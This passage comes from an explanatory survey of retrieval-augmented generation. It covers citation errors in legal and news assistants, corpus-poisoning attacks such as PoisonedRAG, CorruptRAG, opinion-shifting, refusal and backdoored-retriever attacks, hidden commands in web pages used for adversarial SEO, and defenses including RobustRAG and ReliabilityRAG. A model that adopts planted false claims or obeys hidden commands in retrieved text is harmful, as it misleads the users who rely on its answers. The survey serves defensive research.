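Both experiments show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but they don't directly show that the answer came from parametric knowledge. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading, in which the model was following its instructions to answer from the passages, since the altered passage did contain those words. They did not check by hand how often this reading fits.

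Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search models that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards based mainly on the final answer. When given the same passages, none was detectably less susceptible than the original Qwen model. The study could have missed an improvement of a few points, but probably not one of seven or more.

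### Legal research tools

Lawyers have a strong reason to care about citations, and vendors have sold RAG to them as a cure for hallucinations, which are false or invented statements by a language model. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested this claim with 202 legal questions registered in advance. They tested Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, in late May. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* did not publish the study until 2025.

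They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. A response was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without a source.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | About 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

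Legal experts graded the answers by hand. Another grader independently labeled 48 of them, and the labels matched 85% of the time, which suggests that graders who know the field and have detailed criteria can agree well.

Many of the errors involved real documents. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as law and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court struck it down. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule to a US Supreme Court decision that held the opposite. Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases marked as overruled. If so, statements without a source are the ones that most need checking.

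The vendors disputed the results. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). The company had advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free". It stood by that claim in its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, but added that its promise was "not perfection". The claim is defensible only if it means that the links lead to real documents.

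Thomson Reuters reported that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in internal tests based on customers' use, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Some of the gap between this figure and the Stanford study's may come from different questions, but trick questions don't explain it, since the tools did best on questions with a false premise.

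Thomson Reuters had a stronger objection to the first version of the study, which covered only Ask Practical Law AI. That tool searches guides written by lawyers rather than court decisions, and LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) called the difference significant. But the company had refused the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research three times. When it later granted access, they found that AI-Assisted Research hallucinated more often than Ask Practical Law AI.

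These percentages describe products that have since changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for this reason, but it also reports that in April 2026 a US federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared by a lawyer using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The lawyer apparently prepared the brief after August 2025. The case shows that a lawyer can still file such errors, but not how often the tool makes them.

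### News answers

The largest test of news answers comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news in 14 languages, and journalists rated nearly 3,000 responses.

The EBU (2025) reports that 45% of the responses had at least one significant problem. The most common was a missing, misleading or incorrect source, in 31% of responses, while 20% had major errors of fact. According to the EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's responses had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the responses, the other three averaged about 17%.

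The assistants seemed to be improving. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that 51% of responses to questions about BBC news had a significant problem in a BBC study published in February 2025, compared with 37% in the new study. The raters knew their subject, but they worked for organizations that compete with the assistants for an audience, and some of the criteria, such as whether an answer gives enough context, leave room for opinion.

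A repetition of the study in Poland gave similar results, according to Markowska (2026) in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*. A smaller experiment, described in Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, also found frequent citation errors. Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Quebec, with a link to an article for each. Of the 839 links he received, 311 led to an actual article, and only 142 of those articles fully matched the chatbot's summary. By this strict standard, citation precision was 142 / 839, or 17%. This was one person's test with a single prompt, and local news may be harder for chatbots than national news.

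Readers can use a citation to catch an unsupported claim only if they open the source. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

### Does retrieval reduce invented claims?

The best test would be to ask one model the same questions with and without retrieval, under the same instructions. Magesh and colleagues came fairly close by asking GPT-4 their questions without retrieval, since Westlaw's tool appears to run on a version of GPT-4. All three legal products hallucinated less often than GPT-4.

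That is evidence for retrieval, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably led it to give more wrong answers. The legal products also avoided some errors by not answering. When they did answer, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI gave roughly one hallucinated response for every accurate one, while Lexis+ AI gave about one for every four accurate ones.

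Joren et al. and Zeng et al. compared the same models with and without retrieved passages. They found that passages can add correct answers, but also wrong ones if the passages are insufficient or misleading. Retrieval is therefore most likely to reduce invented claims when the corpus is reliable, the search finds the evidence, and the system abstains if the search fails.

Retrieval also changes the kinds of errors that remain. In one of the study's examples, GPT-4 without retrieval made up a provision of law. The legal tools occasionally did this too, but often misdescribed real cases, which Magesh and colleagues consider potentially more dangerous. A lawyer can discover that a case is invented by searching for its name, but has to read a real case to find out that the court decided the opposite.

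## How can planted passages change the answer?

Someone who can add or edit documents can deliberately cause wrong answers, which researchers call corpus poisoning. The attacker only needs to be able to change a source that the indexing program reads, and doesn't need access to the language model or the user's conversation.

A planted passage has to meet two conditions, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The retriever has to rank the passage in the top k, and the model has to adopt its claim. For a single passage, the chance of success is therefore

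$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{in the top }k)\times P(\text{model adopts the claim}\mid\text{in the top }k)$$

Suppose an employee edits the staff wiki page for new parents so that it gives parental leave as 30 weeks. The page ranked third for this question before the edit, and k is 3, so it already met the first condition. The new sentence about the length of the leave will probably bring the page even closer to the question.

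The model now receives three passages with three different figures and no record of who can edit each document. It has to prefer newer information to reject the 2022 policy, but the same preference can favor the wiki page if the page claims to report a recent change. Someone in the personnel department would know that a wiki page can't overrule a policy, but the prompt doesn't include that rule unless the developer has added it, along with a reliable label for where each passage came from.

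Zou and colleagues tested what happens when planted texts meet only one of the conditions. They added five texts per question to the Natural Questions corpus and put the top five passages in the prompt.

| Planted texts | Share of the prompt's passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resemble the question but make no false claim | 100% | 3% |
| Make the false claim, without extra help to rank highly | 48% | 69% |
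| Meet both conditions | 96% | 97% |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system gives the attacker's answer. On HotpotQA, plain false statements filled 99% of the places in the prompt and had a 100% attack success rate, even with nothing done to raise their ranking. An attacker may therefore need little more than a convincing false statement on the right topic.

### What the 97% measures

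In *PoisonedRAG*, the attacker chooses a question and a false answer, such as "Who runs OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and adds five passages to the corpus. The attacker can't read the corpus or query the language model. Zou and colleagues tested one attacker who knows nothing about the retriever and another who has its parameters, which anyone could get if the system used a public embedding model.

The experiments used 100 questions from each of three test sets, all with short factual answers. The retriever was Contriever, which computes one embedding per passage, and the language model was Google's PaLM 2.

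| Test set | Genuine passages in the corpus | Success, retriever unknown | Success, retriever known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 94% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 90% |

Seven other language models, including GPT-4, gave the attacker's answer to 88–97% of the Natural Questions items when the attacker didn't know which retriever was used. Knowing the retriever made little difference, because most retrievers rank a passage highly if it closely resembles the question.

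The researchers counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, which would include a response that mentioned it only to reject it. When they checked the responses by hand, the success rate for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%, while the rate for PaLM 2 rose slightly to 98%.

Five passages make up fewer than two in every million passages in the Natural Questions corpus, but they are enough to fill the whole prompt. Since 96% of the passages in the prompt were planted, the model usually had no genuine evidence to compare them with. The 97% success rate mostly shows that a model will repeat a false claim when all its sources agree on it, as it is more or less instructed to do. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five passages, genuine ones entered the prompt and the success rate fell.

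The attacker also knew the target questions. This is realistic for some questions, such as who runs a famous company, but less so for an employee's question like "baby due in march, how much time do i get". In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) measured the effect of wording with a different attack on Llama-2-7B. The attack succeeded on 57.5% of the original questions, but on only 38.9% when success also required the model to endorse the false answer across three rephrasings.

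### One passage instead of five

An attacker who can plant only one passage has to get the model to use it over the genuine ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that plants a single passage. In the paper's own tests on several datasets, both variants of CorruptRAG manipulated answers more effectively than existing attacks.

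Qian repeated PoisonedRAG with one passage per question and obtained a success rate of 48.2% on Natural Questions, about half the original figure. Besides using fewer passages, Qian used a weaker language model, a smaller corpus and a stricter measure, which used GPT-4 to check whether each response endorsed the false answer or only contained it.

Qian's own attack produces fluent passages, whereas some earlier attacks produced garbled text. The planted passage reached the top five for 76.8% of questions, and the model gave the false answer for 57.5%. If the model gave the false answer only when the passage was in the prompt, it did so in about 75% of those cases (57.5 / 76.8).

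A third single-passage attack, from *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), also did much better than PoisonedRAG. On 100 Natural Questions items, it succeeded on 49 where PoisonedRAG failed, and the reverse happened on only one. So an attacker doesn't necessarily need five passages, even though PoisonedRAG does worse with one.

### Questions the attacker doesn't know

Some attacks target questions the attacker has not seen. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) created passages using one set of questions and tested them on another. An attack succeeded on a question if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. With 50 planted passages, the success rate on Natural Questions was 99.4% for Contriever, 34.3% for a retriever called ANCE and 18.8% for a version of Dense Passage Retriever, the type that the 2020 RAG system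 used.

The passages made for Contriever also worked on questions about other subjects, including 94.1% of a set of financial questions. They hardly worked on other retrievers, even a further-trained version of Contriever, so the attacker would need to know which retriever the system uses.

These results concern only the first condition. Most of the passages were unnatural strings of words that made no claim a model could repeat. When Zou and colleagues applied this attack to a complete RAG system, the passages filled 99% of the places in the prompt but produced the attacker's answer only 1% of the time. Zhong and colleagues also made passages that began with a false conspiracy claim. Ten of these reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions, but they did not test whether a language model would repeat the claim.

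Later attacks work better against broad sets of unknown questions. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) tested an attacker who knows almost nothing about what people will ask and can plant 100 passages. Passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method reached the top ten results for fewer than 6% of MS MARCO questions, and the paper's new method did better. Not all newer retrievers built from large language models are safer. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that their resistance to poisoning varied widely when the attacker had full access to each retriever.

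### Shifting opinions

An attacker may want to change how a system describes a whole subject, such as nuclear power or a political party, more than any single fact. *FlippedRAG* (2025) describes an attack on controversial topics that changes very few documents and doesn't need access to the target system's retriever. Across four subject areas, the attack shifted the opinion in the answers toward the attacker's side by an average of 50%.

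*Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) extends this to many related questions on a topic, and the attacker doesn't need to know their exact wording. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list its scores on a collection of public controversies as 0.49 for the language model Qwen2.5 and 0.48 for Llama 3.1. These scores measure the change in stance over a set of questions, not the share of false answers, and Xu and colleagues warn against comparing them with PoisonedRAG's 97%.

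A change of stance is harder to notice than a false number of weeks. An employee can check 30 weeks against the policy, but a one-sided summary of a debate may contain only true sentences, each supported by its citation. A reader would have to compare many answers, or know the subject well, to see that the arguments on one side are missing.

### Refusals and tampered retrievers

Planted passages can also stop a system from answering. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested three attacks meant to make the system refuse particular questions with replies such as "I don't know". The attacks succeeded on 59–87% of Natural Questions items and 69–100% of HotpotQA items.

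Such an attack could easily pass for an ordinary search failure. The example company's prompt tells the model to say so when it can't find the answer, so an employee who gets this reply about parental leave will probably assume the policy isn't in the index. A firm could use the same method to keep a system from discussing complaints about the firm's products.

Other attacks aim to block every question that contains a certain word or name, and their results varied much more. On Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 99%, 35% and 0% for three of these attacks. The last two did worse than their inventors had reported.

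An attacker can also tamper with the retriever itself. Xu and colleagues describe attacks in which someone trains an embedding model to retrieve the attacker's passages when a question contains a certain word. The model can behave normally on all other questions, so ordinary tests of search quality may not reveal the change. In another attack they describe, the tampered model introduces demographic bias. Zhang and colleagues consider such attacks often unrealistic because the attacker has to alter the victim's retriever. The risk is greatest for organizations that download an embedding model from an unknown publisher.

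### From the laboratory to real systems

Zhang and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG succeeded only 62% of the time on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, compared with the 97% originally reported. They attribute the gap mainly to the choice of language model. The difference was larger when they added more passages with the correct answer to the corpus, first a moderate number and then a large one.

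| Attack on Natural Questions | Original corpus | More correct passages | Many more correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, the variant that held up better | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| A refusal attack | 87% | 5% | 4% |

In the original corpus, the search usually found only one correct passage, so planted ones could easily outnumber it. The extra correct passages competed with the planted ones for places in the prompt and gave the model more evidence against the false claim. CorruptRAG remained more effective because each of its passages is more persuasive, although in this test it apparently used several per question instead of one.

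A well-known public fact appears in thousands of documents, so a question about it resembles the case of the enlarged corpora. A company's parental leave terms may appear in only one policy, so a question about them is closer to the case of the original corpus, or even easier to attack. The overall attack success rate for a system is therefore a poor guide to the questions that matter most to a particular attacker.

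A larger corpus offers less protection. Qian increased the corpus 210-fold, from 100,000 to 21 million passages, but most of the added passages had nothing to do with any given question. The share of questions for which the planted passage reached the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2%. The attack success rate fell further, from 59.8% to 41.5%.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that many experiments also leave out two steps of a real system, splitting documents into pieces and reranking the pieces. They report that existing attacks weaken considerably when a system includes these steps, because a piece can lose the text that made the whole document rank highly. For PoisonedRAG, the best 128-token piece kept only 32% of the document's similarity to the question. With their own attack, which takes both steps into account, the figure was 81%.

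I doubt splitting would have hurt the original PoisonedRAG passages this much. Zou and colleagues limited the false statement in each one to about 30 words, so a whole passage should fit in a 128-token piece. The result is more convincing for longer documents. In a conversation, a system may rewrite each question using earlier messages. Zhang and colleagues found that this weakened attacks because the planted passages no longer matched the search query.

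Newer language models remain vulnerable, but the evidence is limited. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) gave five models genuine computer security documents along with planted ones containing dangerous advice. GPT-5.3 passed on the advice in 7 of 15 cases (46.7%) and Llama 4 in 14 of 15 (93.3%). Thornton put the documents directly in the context, so these rates concern only the second condition. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found a Claude model markedly more resistant than the others they tested, especially to false answers.

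Some attacks also fail because the model already has the right answer. In about 18% of the failed attacks Qian examined, the model gave a well-established fact from its training, such as the speed of light, instead of the planted claim. Questions about a company's private policies have no such protection.

People may notice and remove a planted passage before anyone asks the question it targets. Qian asked ten people with experience in language research to rate 600 documents for suspiciousness. They flagged 83.3% of the passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method, 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's, 14.7% of Qian's fluent passages and 7.3% of genuine ones. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. The raters were looking for suspicious text, which few people do when reading a staff wiki.

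### Late-interaction and hybrid search

Late interaction might make poisoning harder because a planted passage needs a good match for each of the question's vectors. It might also make poisoning easier because irrelevant text in the passage barely lowers its MaxSim score. The table gives some evidence from three studies, showing how often a planted item reached the top 20 results in Zhong and colleagues' study and the top ten in the other two.

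| Test | Late interaction | Single vector |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues: 50 passages, unknown questions | ColBERT: 20.1% | 18.8–99.4%, depending on the retriever |
| Qian: one passage, known question, made for a different retriever | ColBERTv2: 61.4% | 57.2–72.8% |
| Page images: one planted image, unknown questions | ColPali: 26.4% | DSE: 41.9% |

The last row comes from *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025). DSE computes one embedding for each page image, unlike ColPali.

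Late interaction was never the weakest design, but some single-vector retrievers did slightly better. ColBERT's rate depended strongly on passage length. It was 11.5% with planted passages of 50 tokens, the length Zhong and colleagues used for the other retrievers, and reached 20.1% only with passages of 250 tokens. ColPali's advantage disappeared when the attacker knew the questions in advance.

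Only Qian measured the effect on final answers. The attack succeeded on 37.2% of questions with ColBERTv2, within the 34.6–44.1% range for the four single-vector retrievers in the transfer test. No study here tested an attack built specifically for a current late-interaction model and measured its effect on the final answer, so the evidence is too weak to recommend late interaction as protection.

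Results for hybrid search are more contradictory. Zhong and colleagues found that their passages for Contriever never reached BM25's top 20. Thornton tested 50 attacks on a collection of computer security questions and answers. Each attack planted two documents, and both had to reach the top five. Both did so in 38% of attacks with embeddings alone and in none with hybrid search.

When Thornton designed the attack to fool both parts of the search, the rate with hybrid search rose to 20–44%. That test used 2,000 documents instead of 67,941, which probably made it easier for planted documents to reach the top five. On a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, both planted documents reached the top five in all 25 attacks, with or without BM25. Thornton still reports 0% success there because the documents also appeared for harmless questions, which would make them easier to discover, but a person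 who asked the target question would still have received them.

Qian found a much smaller benefit from hybrid search. The share of questions for which the planted passage reached the top ten fell from 84.6% to 79.2%, and the attack success rate from 57.5% to 52.3%. The benefit was probably smaller because Qian's attack starts with a genuine passage about the question, which already shares words with it. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) supports this explanation, attributing most of BM25's losses to the wording that planted passages share with the question. With the embedding model BGE-small, passages that relied only on this resemblance appeared in the results for every target question on both test sets. BM25 therefore works well against strings of odd words but poorly against fluent, false passages on the right topic.

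### Propaganda on the open web

A chatbot that searches the web can retrieve text from any site its search engine has found, so an attacker can plant passages by publishing them online. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have few human readers, so researchers suspect that the articles are aimed at search engines and language models.

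In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of 450 responses, and 56 responses contained links to the network's articles. NewsGuard presented this as evidence that the network had "infected" Western AI tools.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The references appeared mostly in responses to questions on narrow subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that these gaps in coverage explain the references better than successful manipulation does.

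Part of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and as someone who wanted to spread it. The last two make a model more likely to repeat the claim than an ordinary question would. A repeated claim also may not have come from the network, since other sites carry the same claims and the model may have learned them in training. The 56 links are stronger evidence, but they come to only about 12% of responses, not far from the 8% in the Harvard study. That study was small too, and its result depends on which subjects the researchers chose.

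The two explanations are compatible. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that planted passages succeed most when there are few correct ones to compete with, which is why a gap in coverage helps an attacker. A network that publishes millions of articles doesn't have to predict which questions people will ask, because some of its articles will match questions that nobody else has answered. The Harvard study convinces me that chatbots don't generally repeat this propaganda. It doesn't show that the network's articles are harmless where they are the only source, and it can't establish what the network's operators intend. Publishing more reliable material on neglected subjects, as the study recommends, would help under either explanation.

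### Companies that want to be recommended

Businesses that want to influence what chatbots recommend can use generative engine optimization, which means changing web pages so that AI search systems use them more prominently, much as search engine optimization aims for a higher place in a list of links. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) introduced the name in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* and found that adding quotations, statistics or references to a page could increase its visibility in the answer by up to 40%. Repeating keywords, an old trick for search engines, did little.

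These changes can be honest, and some make a page more useful. They mainly affect the second condition, because the pages were already among the search results. Lower-ranked pages gained the most. Adding references more than doubled the visibility of the page ranked fifth, while the top page lost visibility on average. Evidently, a low-ranked passage can still shape the answer once it is in the prompt.

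Less honest methods also work on commercial systems. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) showed that specially written pages could lead Bing and Perplexity to promote one product and discredit its competitors. Some of this manipulation relies on commands hidden in the page rather than on false claims. The paper describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by manipulating the answers whatever its competitors do, but the recommendations get worse for everyone when all sellers do it.

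## Which defenses work against planted passages?

The example company could keep the wiki page with the false "30 weeks" out of the index, filter it out of the search results, outvote it with other passages, or trace and delete it after an employee complains. Each defense depends on an assumption that a capable attacker will try to break.

### Before indexing

The simplest defense is to control who can write to the corpus. The company could index only documents from the personnel department, or hold back every wiki edit until someone has reviewed it. This works if the attacker has no account with write access and the reviewer can recognize a false claim. A reviewer with the leave policy at hand would catch "30 weeks" but might approve a one-sided summary made up of true sentences. Leaving out the wiki would also remove useful advice that isn't in the policies, such as telling new parents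 to agree on who will cover their projects. Nobody can review every page in advance for an assistant that searches the open web, but its developer can restrict it to a list of sites.

A milder control is to keep a source record for each passage, with its author, date and original document. The program can then label the passages in the prompt, and the developer can add a rule that a wiki page never overrules a policy. Xu and colleagues mention a method called Proof-Carrying Answers, which attaches a cryptographic record to the path from evidence to answer. Such a record can show that a passage came unaltered from a particular source, but not that the passage is true, so a false passage that an employee adds to the wiki from their own account would still have a valid record.

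The company could also repeat the correct figure in the handbook, the benefits page and a list of common questions, since most attacks did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tested them on enlarged corpora. But someone has to update every copy when the figure changes, or copies of the old figure will outnumber those of the new one.

### Filters during the search

Some filters remove passages with unnatural wording. They usually measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the tokens of a text improbable:

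$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here n is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/100, the perplexity would be 100.

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, measured the perplexity of genuine and poisoned documents with GPT-2, an older language model. These are their results on Natural Questions:

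| Document | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 143 |
| With odd tokens chosen to fool the retriever ANCE | 5,726 |
| With odd tokens chosen to fool Contriever | 989 |
| With odd tokens chosen to fool Multilingual E5 | 113 |
| With the target question added | 119 |
| Rewritten by a language model to rank highly | 74 |

A filter that removed everything with perplexity above 500 would catch the attacks on ANCE and Contriever. No threshold can catch the last three without also removing typical genuine text, because their poisoned documents have lower perplexity than the genuine ones. Language models write by choosing probable tokens, so an attacker who uses one gets low perplexity without extra effort. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a passage is true. "Employees may take 30 weeks of paid parental leave" differs from the real policy by one number, so its perplexity is probably similar.

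Other filters look for passages that are too similar to each other. *TrustRAG* (2025) divides the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and treats a dense group as suspicious. It assumes that an attacker who uses the same method to make several passages for one question will produce near copies. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies a similar idea to the corpus before the system selects the top-k, and excludes documents very close to the center of a cluster.

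The clustering step detects near copies, so it should do little against attacks that plant a single passage. It could also flag genuine documents, since those can be near copies too. The two leave policies differ only by a year and a number, and a filter that removed such pairs could delete the right answer along with the outdated one.

### Testing small parts of a passage

Pathmanathan and colleagues' two defenses, RAGPart and RAGMask, assume that a poisoned document owes its high rank to a small part of its text.

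RAGPart divides each document into fragments, embeds each one, and averages the embeddings in different combinations. Suppose an attacker stuffs one fragment with words that raise its dot product with the question to 30, while the other fragments score 3. An average of three fragments that includes the stuffed one scores (30 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 12, so the document loses most of its advantage. Five fragments give ten combinations of three. The system searches once with each combination and returns the documents that appear most often.

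If a combination misleads the search only when at least two of its fragments are poisoned, an attacker who poisons two of the five fragments controls three of the ten combinations. An attacker who poisons three fragments controls seven combinations, which is enough to win the vote. The defense also needs ten embeddings per document, while an ordinary index needs one.

RAGMask starts with more candidate documents than the system needs. It hides a few tokens of a document at a time and recomputes the document's similarity to the question. If the similarity falls sharply, RAGMask removes those tokens. It then ranks the cleaned documents. With 20 candidates of 150 tokens each and 5 tokens hidden at a time, this takes 600 extra encoder runs per question. That is a lot of computation, though an encoder is usually much smaller than the language model that writes the answer.

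RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced how often searches returned a poisoned document in tests with four retrievers, four attacks and two collections. RAGPart blocked slightly more attacks, while RAGMask lost fewer relevant documents. The attacks added text to documents unrelated to the question to raise their ranking, which makes them easier to catch with defenses that look for a few influential words.

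Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can stop a document containing only the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin." Neither can stop the false sentence on the wiki page, which is on topic and ranks highly without any tricks.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system designed to limit the damage each planted passage can do when some are retrieved. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help, and the system then combines the answers. A planted passage can change the answer drawn from it, but not the answers drawn from the others.

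A simple vote shows why this helps. Suppose a search of the company's many pages about parental leave returns ten passages. Seven give 20 weeks, two give 12 weeks and one gives no answer, so 20 weeks leads by five votes. Each passage an attacker corrupts can reduce that lead by at most two votes, by turning a vote for 20 weeks into a vote for 12.

| Corrupted passages | Votes for 20 weeks | Votes for 12 weeks | Lead |
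|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The right answer still wins if an attacker corrupts any two passages, whatever the attacker writes, but it may lose if the attacker corrupts three. An attacker who wanted "30 weeks" would need to corrupt four, because that answer starts with no votes. The two outdated passages help the attacker even though nobody planted them.

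Voting works for multiple-choice questions, where identical answers are easy to count. Answers to open questions can agree in different words, so one RobustRAG method counts keywords instead. It counts each keyword at most once per answer, drops the rare ones, and asks the model to answer from the remaining keywords without the passages. With the settings for short answers and nine answers to the leave question, a keyword would have to appear in at least two answers to be kept. A single planted "30 weeks" would be dropped, but "12 weeks" and "20 weeks" would both remain, and the model would have to choose between them without any dates.

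A second method combines the model's predictions as it writes. For each new token, the system runs the model once per passage and adds up the probabilities. Each passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so no single planted passage can dominate the sum. For long answers, if the totals for the top two tokens are too close, the system uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

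### What the certificates cover

With these limits, Xiang and colleagues can certify an answer, meaning they can prove it stays correct whatever text an attacker inserts. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defense. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions with such a proof.

With one planted passage among ten, it was 69–71% on multiple-choice questions about current events, 31–38% on open questions from the same source, and 26–36% on Natural Questions. Each figure comes from 100 questions, with passages from Google Search and models of 7 billion parameters. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with the vote for multiple choice and the keyword method for everything else. Biographies have a quality score from 0 to 100 instead of a percentage.

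| Test | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| Open questions, current events | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| Natural Questions | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

A certified figure is a minimum, and real attacks usually do less damage than it allows for. In a test with a planted PoisonedRAG passage, the same system still answered 64% of the open questions on current events correctly.

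RobustRAG usually lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly for short answers, though its token-by-token method cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on current events from 69% to 62%. Putting the passages into groups of three removed this loss but left fewer answers certified, because one planted passage then spoils a whole group. Reducing answers to keywords loses much of the information a biography needs. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

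*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) later found larger drops in performance when it tested the keyword method with GPT-4o-mini and no attack. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 66.6% to 60.4%, and the score for biographies fell from 81 to 61.2.

### When only one honest passage has the answer

RobustRAG can guarantee a correct answer only if the useful honest passages outnumber the planted ones. Suppose the current leave policy, which gives 20 weeks, is the only honest passage with a figure, and a planted passage gives 30. The other honest passages lead to "I don't know", and the vote is tied one to one. With so few answers, the keyword method keeps every keyword, so the model receives both figures and has to pick one.

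Xiang and colleagues think no defense that uses only the retrieved text can handle these cases, since a person reading the same passages couldn't tell which to trust either. They consider rank and date unreliable because an attacker can manipulate both. But if only the personnel department can create a secure source record for a policy, that record would give the company a reason to trust one passage over several others, which it can't get by counting votes.

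Answering from each passage separately also fails when no single passage is enough. If one passage has the 20-week rule and another has the exception for new employees, the model can't combine them. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer. Pathmanathan and colleagues object that real searches often don't return several passages that each contain the full answer, and that calling the language model once per passage takes too much computation for many systems.

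### Giving weight to rank

ReliabilityRAG, a system by Shen and colleagues, also starts with a separate answer from each passage. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives those passages to the language model. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. Because the language model receives whole passages instead of keywords, it can still write a good long answer.

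The table compares the two systems when each uses GPT-4o-mini and ten passages. The planted passage contained a command, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted passages that make false claims.

| System and test | No attack | Planted passage ranked 1st | Planted passage ranked 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, Natural Questions | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| RobustRAG, Natural Questions | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
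| ReliabilityRAG, Natural Questions | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary RAG, biographies | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, biographies | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG, biographies | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no performance when there is no attack, and it works best when the planted passage ranks low. It also has a mathematical guarantee, but of a weaker kind than RobustRAG's. The probability that it filters out every planted passage approaches 1 as the number of passages grows, if the attacker controls at most a fifth of them and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes.

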